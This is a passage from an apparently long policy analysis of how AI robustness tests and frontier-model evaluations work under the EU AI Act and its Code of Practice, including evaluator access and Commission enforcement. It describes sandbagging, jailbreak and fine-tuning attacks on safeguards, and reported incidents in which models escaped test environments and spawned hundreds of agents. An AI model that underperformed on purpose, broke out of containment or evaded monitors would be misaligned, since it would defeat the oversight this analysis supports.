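- Part 1 gives background on existing methods, and Europe adopted it in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023)). It distinguishes statistical methods, mathematical proofs and experiments that rely partly on expert judgement.
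- Part 2 explains how to choose and use proofs, which are of little help with text.
- Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft in February 2026 (DIN's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026)). It is the most promising part for generative models, because comparing performance before and after a change works for any output that someone can score.

The statistical methods in this series don't depend on the type of output, so Tamponi and colleagues' complaint that the series leaves generative models largely uncovered is too strong for those methods. But the series does not specify which changes matter for a benefits chatbot or how large a drop is acceptable, and Article 15 leaves both questions open.

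### General standards or layers for each sector

The planned standards are meant to cover AI systems in general. The listing for the accuracy standard describes it as "not specific to any particular sector" (StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*). The Commission's research centre has also argued for a small number of general standards, with rules for individual sectors only where strictly necessary.

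General standards have advantages. One document can cover both a CV-screening tool and a benefits chatbot, and a company that sells several products needs only one procedure. A general standard also lets providers adopt better methods as they appear. If a standard from 2024 had required AgentDojo's standard attack by name, providers would now be running a test that GPT-5 Mini passes without any added defence.

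Tamponi and colleagues object that such standards leave providers with too many choices. A general standard can't specify for every product what must stay stable and under which changes, so a provider could choose the changes its system handles best and still formally comply. They also consider it hardly feasible for standards to be both general and "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", as the research centre wants. The Commission's formal request supports their case more, because it allows specifications for particular uses and expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

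They propose general standards to set the principles and vocabulary, and standards for each field, such as healthcare, to identify its typical risks. A catalogue for each field would list the changes a system may face, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The standards bodies would maintain a public repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute new tests and their own experience. The repository would also direct providers to suitable regulatory sandboxes, where national authorities supervise the testing of new systems under realistic conditions.

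The repository addresses the problem of speed but creates a legal problem. A standard has legal effect only after the Commission cites it, and Tamponi and colleagues accept that contributions to the repository would be merely informative. A provider that used the best recent test from the repository would therefore gain no presumption of conformity, while one that used an outdated test from a cited standard might. Someone would also have to vet the contributions, since companies have an interest in recommending tests that their products pass. Standards for each field would also add to the workload of a committee that has not yet drafted the general standard on robustness.

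Sectors are also not always the most useful way to divide up tests for generative systems. A CV-screening tool and a tool that marks school essays belong to different areas of the Act, but both read documents by people who benefit from a high score, so both need the same test for hidden instructions, even though a successful attack would cause different harm in each case. It might therefore be better to standardise test methods by the kind of input a system receives and what it can do, and let each sector set its own acceptable failure rates. This would require fewer documents than full standards for every sector, and would still give providers the numbers that the current drafts seem likely to omit.

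### Who writes the standards

Whoever drafts the acceptance criteria strongly influences what the law requires in practice. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

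The Commission replied that it does not know the experts' affiliations, because the platform it can access shows only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey doesn't fully resolve the complaint, because a consultant counted as independent may still have a technology company as a client. The Commission also argued, correctly, that the work needs people with technical and industry experience, but disclosing whom they work for would not exclude them.

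Access to the texts is also disputed. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission holds that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited, and that drafts and minutes can stay confidential. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the choices.

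The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency matters in drafting measures that play a key role in applying EU law, and encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open. Her suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, but they come early enough to affect the standards on accuracy and robustness, for which the committee has yet to issue a draft.

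## How tests of general-purpose models are checked

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they meet Article 55 of the AI Act without waiting for a European standard, by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing. Under the Code, the provider runs the tests, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. Because the provider also profits from a favourable result, the credibility of the tests depends heavily on who else examines the evidence.

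The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it has to show compliance in another way. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

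### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the rules for tests in the full risk assessment, which a provider carries out at least before releasing a model. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests, which don't have to follow the appendix.

The Code requires tests to be rigorous, meaning that they have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They must also bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it no tools or stopped it too early. Providers must therefore adjust the tools, instructions and computing time, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. At a minimum, the testers' skill must match that of the people likely to misuse the model, and the test set-up must match the one the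 model will have in real products.

Elicitation makes these results a poor basis for declaring accuracy under Article 15. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 20% of independent attempts. An attacker who can try ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, and that figure matters most for systemic risk. A customer who uses the model once for an equally hard legitimate task has a 20% chance.

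Providers must also test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken later. The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. For example, filters need little testing if the model plainly can't help anyone build a weapon, but a great deal if they are all that stops it from helping.

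The testers need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a relevant doctorate or three years of experience in the field. They should also have enough time, which under the Code is 20 working days for most risks and methods. Their budget must cover engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

The provider then sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, five samples would include a case of cheating only 41% of the time, compared with more than 99% for 50 samples. Providers must also add any runs that matter for understanding a risk, but they choose which runs qualify. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and it probably should for any test that a release decision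 depends on.

### Unreliable but not dangerous

Article 55 concerns systemic risk, so inaccuracy alone does not breach it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Every signatory must assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

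The Code treats poor accuracy and robustness as possible causes of these and other risks. Its list of risk sources includes "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to hallucinate, and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The last has the most obvious connection to risk, since a user who removes the guardrails gets whatever dangerous help the model can give.

Unreliability can lower or raise the risk a model poses. If a model gets each step of a 20-step weapon recipe right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole recipe is right only 12% of the time. The same error rate in an agent that helps run a power grid could cause a major accident.

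Signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four, including risks to public health. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million medical questions a day, and one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and under the Code a model's reach can increase a risk. The legal definition covers only risks specific to very high ability, and it can be read to include or exclude these errors. The provider could argue that they come from a lack of ability, but one could reply that people wouldn't trust a weaker model with such questions.

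Article 55 mostly does not cover models that are unreliable in more ordinary ways, and Article 15 covers them only when they are part of a high-risk system.

### External evaluators and the two exemptions

A signatory must test its model and also have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. A fee for one evaluation may be compatible with this, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from the signatory would have trouble claiming independence.

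Under one of the Code's two exemptions, a provider does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. This saves providers from repeating expensive tests for a slightly smaller version of an old model.

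The exemption could also let risk increase gradually from model to model. The Code allows providers to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but it isn't explicit about whether an exempted model can become the reference for the next one. If it can, five successive models could each be treated as nearly the same as the one before, even if the fifth is clearly more capable than the first. Comparing every model with the last one that outsiders tested would prevent this.

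The other exemption applies if a provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is hard to police as long as the provider judges who is qualified. The AI Office has begun work on common criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators.

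External testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. This access must include the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days.

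### What an evaluator can see

Under the Code, external evaluators must get adequate access to the model, but the right amount depends on the risk and the method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a scale that makes this more concrete. It starts from three kinds of access to the model:

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What she can check |
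|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Whether she can find a dangerous ability or a jailbreak and, if she also gets a version that doesn't refuse, how much the safeguards block |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as the probabilities of tokens | Small differences in performance, with less noise, and how likely a particular rare answer is |
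| White-box | All internal values, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Whether a little training removes the safeguards or brings out an ability that the model did not show |

An evaluator with black-box access would need about three million answers without a particular dangerous instruction before she could conclude that the model writes it less than once in a million answers. With access to token probabilities, she can calculate the chance of that exact text directly, but not the chance of every other equally dangerous wording.

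White-box access helps most with detecting sandbagging. If a model solves 10% of hacking tasks and then 60% after brief training on a few examples, it probably had the skill before the training. An evaluator who can only send prompts might have reported the 10%. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find latent risks.

Charnock and colleagues pair each kind of access with an amount of background information, such as details of training data and internal test results, and match the three resulting levels to what the Code means by "appropriate". Black-box access with minimal information is current best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information is the state of the art and might suit a clearly more capable model. White-box access with comprehensive information goes beyond the state of the art, and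 they would consider it for a step change in capabilities or when the release decision depends on the results.

This mapping is somewhat lenient towards providers. According to one of the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, so black-box access would often not be enough for a new leading model. Appendix 3 also includes internal activity and gradients (which show how small changes to a model would affect its output) in what evaluators should get "as appropriate", so a provider can't treat white-box access as merely optional.

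Evaluators have often had much less time than the 20 working days in the Code. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They also report that outside evaluators receive inconsistent access and information they often can't verify.

Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the provider. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and someone who has studied the safety filters knows how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that allow deep tests without handing over the model, temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and secure reading rooms. They consider the risks manageable, partly because other industries use such methods. They also argue that the benefits of expanding access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies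 already invite outside evaluators voluntarily. This second argument is weaker, because companies have mostly volunteered limited access, which is little evidence of the value of full access.

### What providers disclose, and METR's check

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison showed that developers test for cyberattack and weapons risks, but knowing that a test was run is little evidence of how hard the testers tried. Results from different developers can also be hard to compare, as they are for prompt injection.

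Outside testing remains uneven too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. In September 2026, executives of several companies, including Meta, signed a document in the United States pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But their governments may limit which evaluators they can use. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 when it was released.

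An outside review can change how readers see a company's report even when it agrees with the conclusion. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

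The reason a risk is judged low matters as much as the judgement itself. Good safeguards may still keep the risk low for the next model, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe stops applying when a more capable one arrives. The Code requires providers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and on METR's analysis a large gain in capability is the obvious one.

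METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, such as methods for evading a monitor, so somebody independent has to read the full version.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers between Monday 24 and Wednesday 26 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. It had gained the powers on 2 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August. On the same day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* said the powers were first used "this week". A law firm's summary on Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August.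 That date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on that weekend.

According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 companies mentioned in several reports refers to a set of requests about copyright and summaries of training data. Another set, on safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

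On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI models created more than 700 agents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

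Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission about the first incidents before the public learned of them. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A reporting duty can't make companies report incidents they haven't noticed, and she also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

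Virkkunen also told journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, but Recital 114 lets them use either their own staff or outsiders. The firmer requirement comes from the Code, with its two exemptions. Meta never signed the Code, so it has not committed to that requirement.

Another dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks during development too, which fits a broad reading of the Act. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and a court may have to decide.

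### When the Commission can test a model itself

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers to its questions are insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 92* page also allows it to do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

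Access to models used to depend on providers' goodwill. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos. Since August, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

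The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an infringement at first sight. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad access powers in the draft regulation.

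The Commission can also make a provider switch off logs that would record the evaluation, to the extent needed to protect it. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and train its next model on them. But companies also use logs to detect model theft, and Charnock and colleagues list such records among the safeguards that make deep access acceptable. A log kept by a third party, which neither side could read without cause, might meet both concerns.

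Finding independent experts may be harder than getting access to a model. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert had with a provider in at least the preceding 12 months. The field is small, and many of the best-qualified evaluators have recently worked with the leading companies. These ties do not automatically disqualify them, but if the Commission appoints them, the provider or the public may question the result.

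### The case for public verification

The requests for information mostly produce more statements from providers. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They say the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

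The AI Office could verify a provider's results without repeating every test. If a provider reports 100 results and 20 are seriously wrong, re-running ten chosen at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the errors. Spot checks would also give providers a reason to get all 100 right. They would not reveal a test that the provider should have run but didn't, or a weak argument built on correct numbers, which is closer to what METR found.

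Even spot checks need skilled people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

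Companies object to the cost, the threat to their secrets and how detailed the rules are. External evaluations take up staff who would otherwise build or protect models, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that shared formats for tests and reports would lower the cost, because a company could use the same evidence in several countries. This would help more with paperwork and standard tests than with evaluations that experts have to design for a particular model.

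The confidentiality objection is strongest for weights, because a leak can't be undone, and much weaker for test results and sample answers, which an evaluator can check without being able to copy the model. Starting with test results and sample answers, and demanding weights only when a specific question requires them, would reduce the risk of a leak. The implementing regulation already requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

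When Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, it said the Code went far beyond the Act. Evaluators complain of nearly the opposite, that words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" let a provider offer five days of black-box access and call it enough. The Code is detailed about which subjects a provider must cover but leaves the required depth largely open. More precise minimums for access could help both sides, since companies would spend less time negotiating each evaluation.

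The AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, a more intensive check in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Evaluators could see models that the company uses only internally, and incidents that were never reported. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the Office invited experts to propose ways of conducting these evaluations, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027.

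Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. The AI Office is therefore considering cooling-off periods and staff rotation. It also wants views on what evaluators may publish, and on whether their reports should show where the company removed material and whether the removal affects the conclusions. In the Anthropic case, readers of the public version would have learned from such a note that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse.
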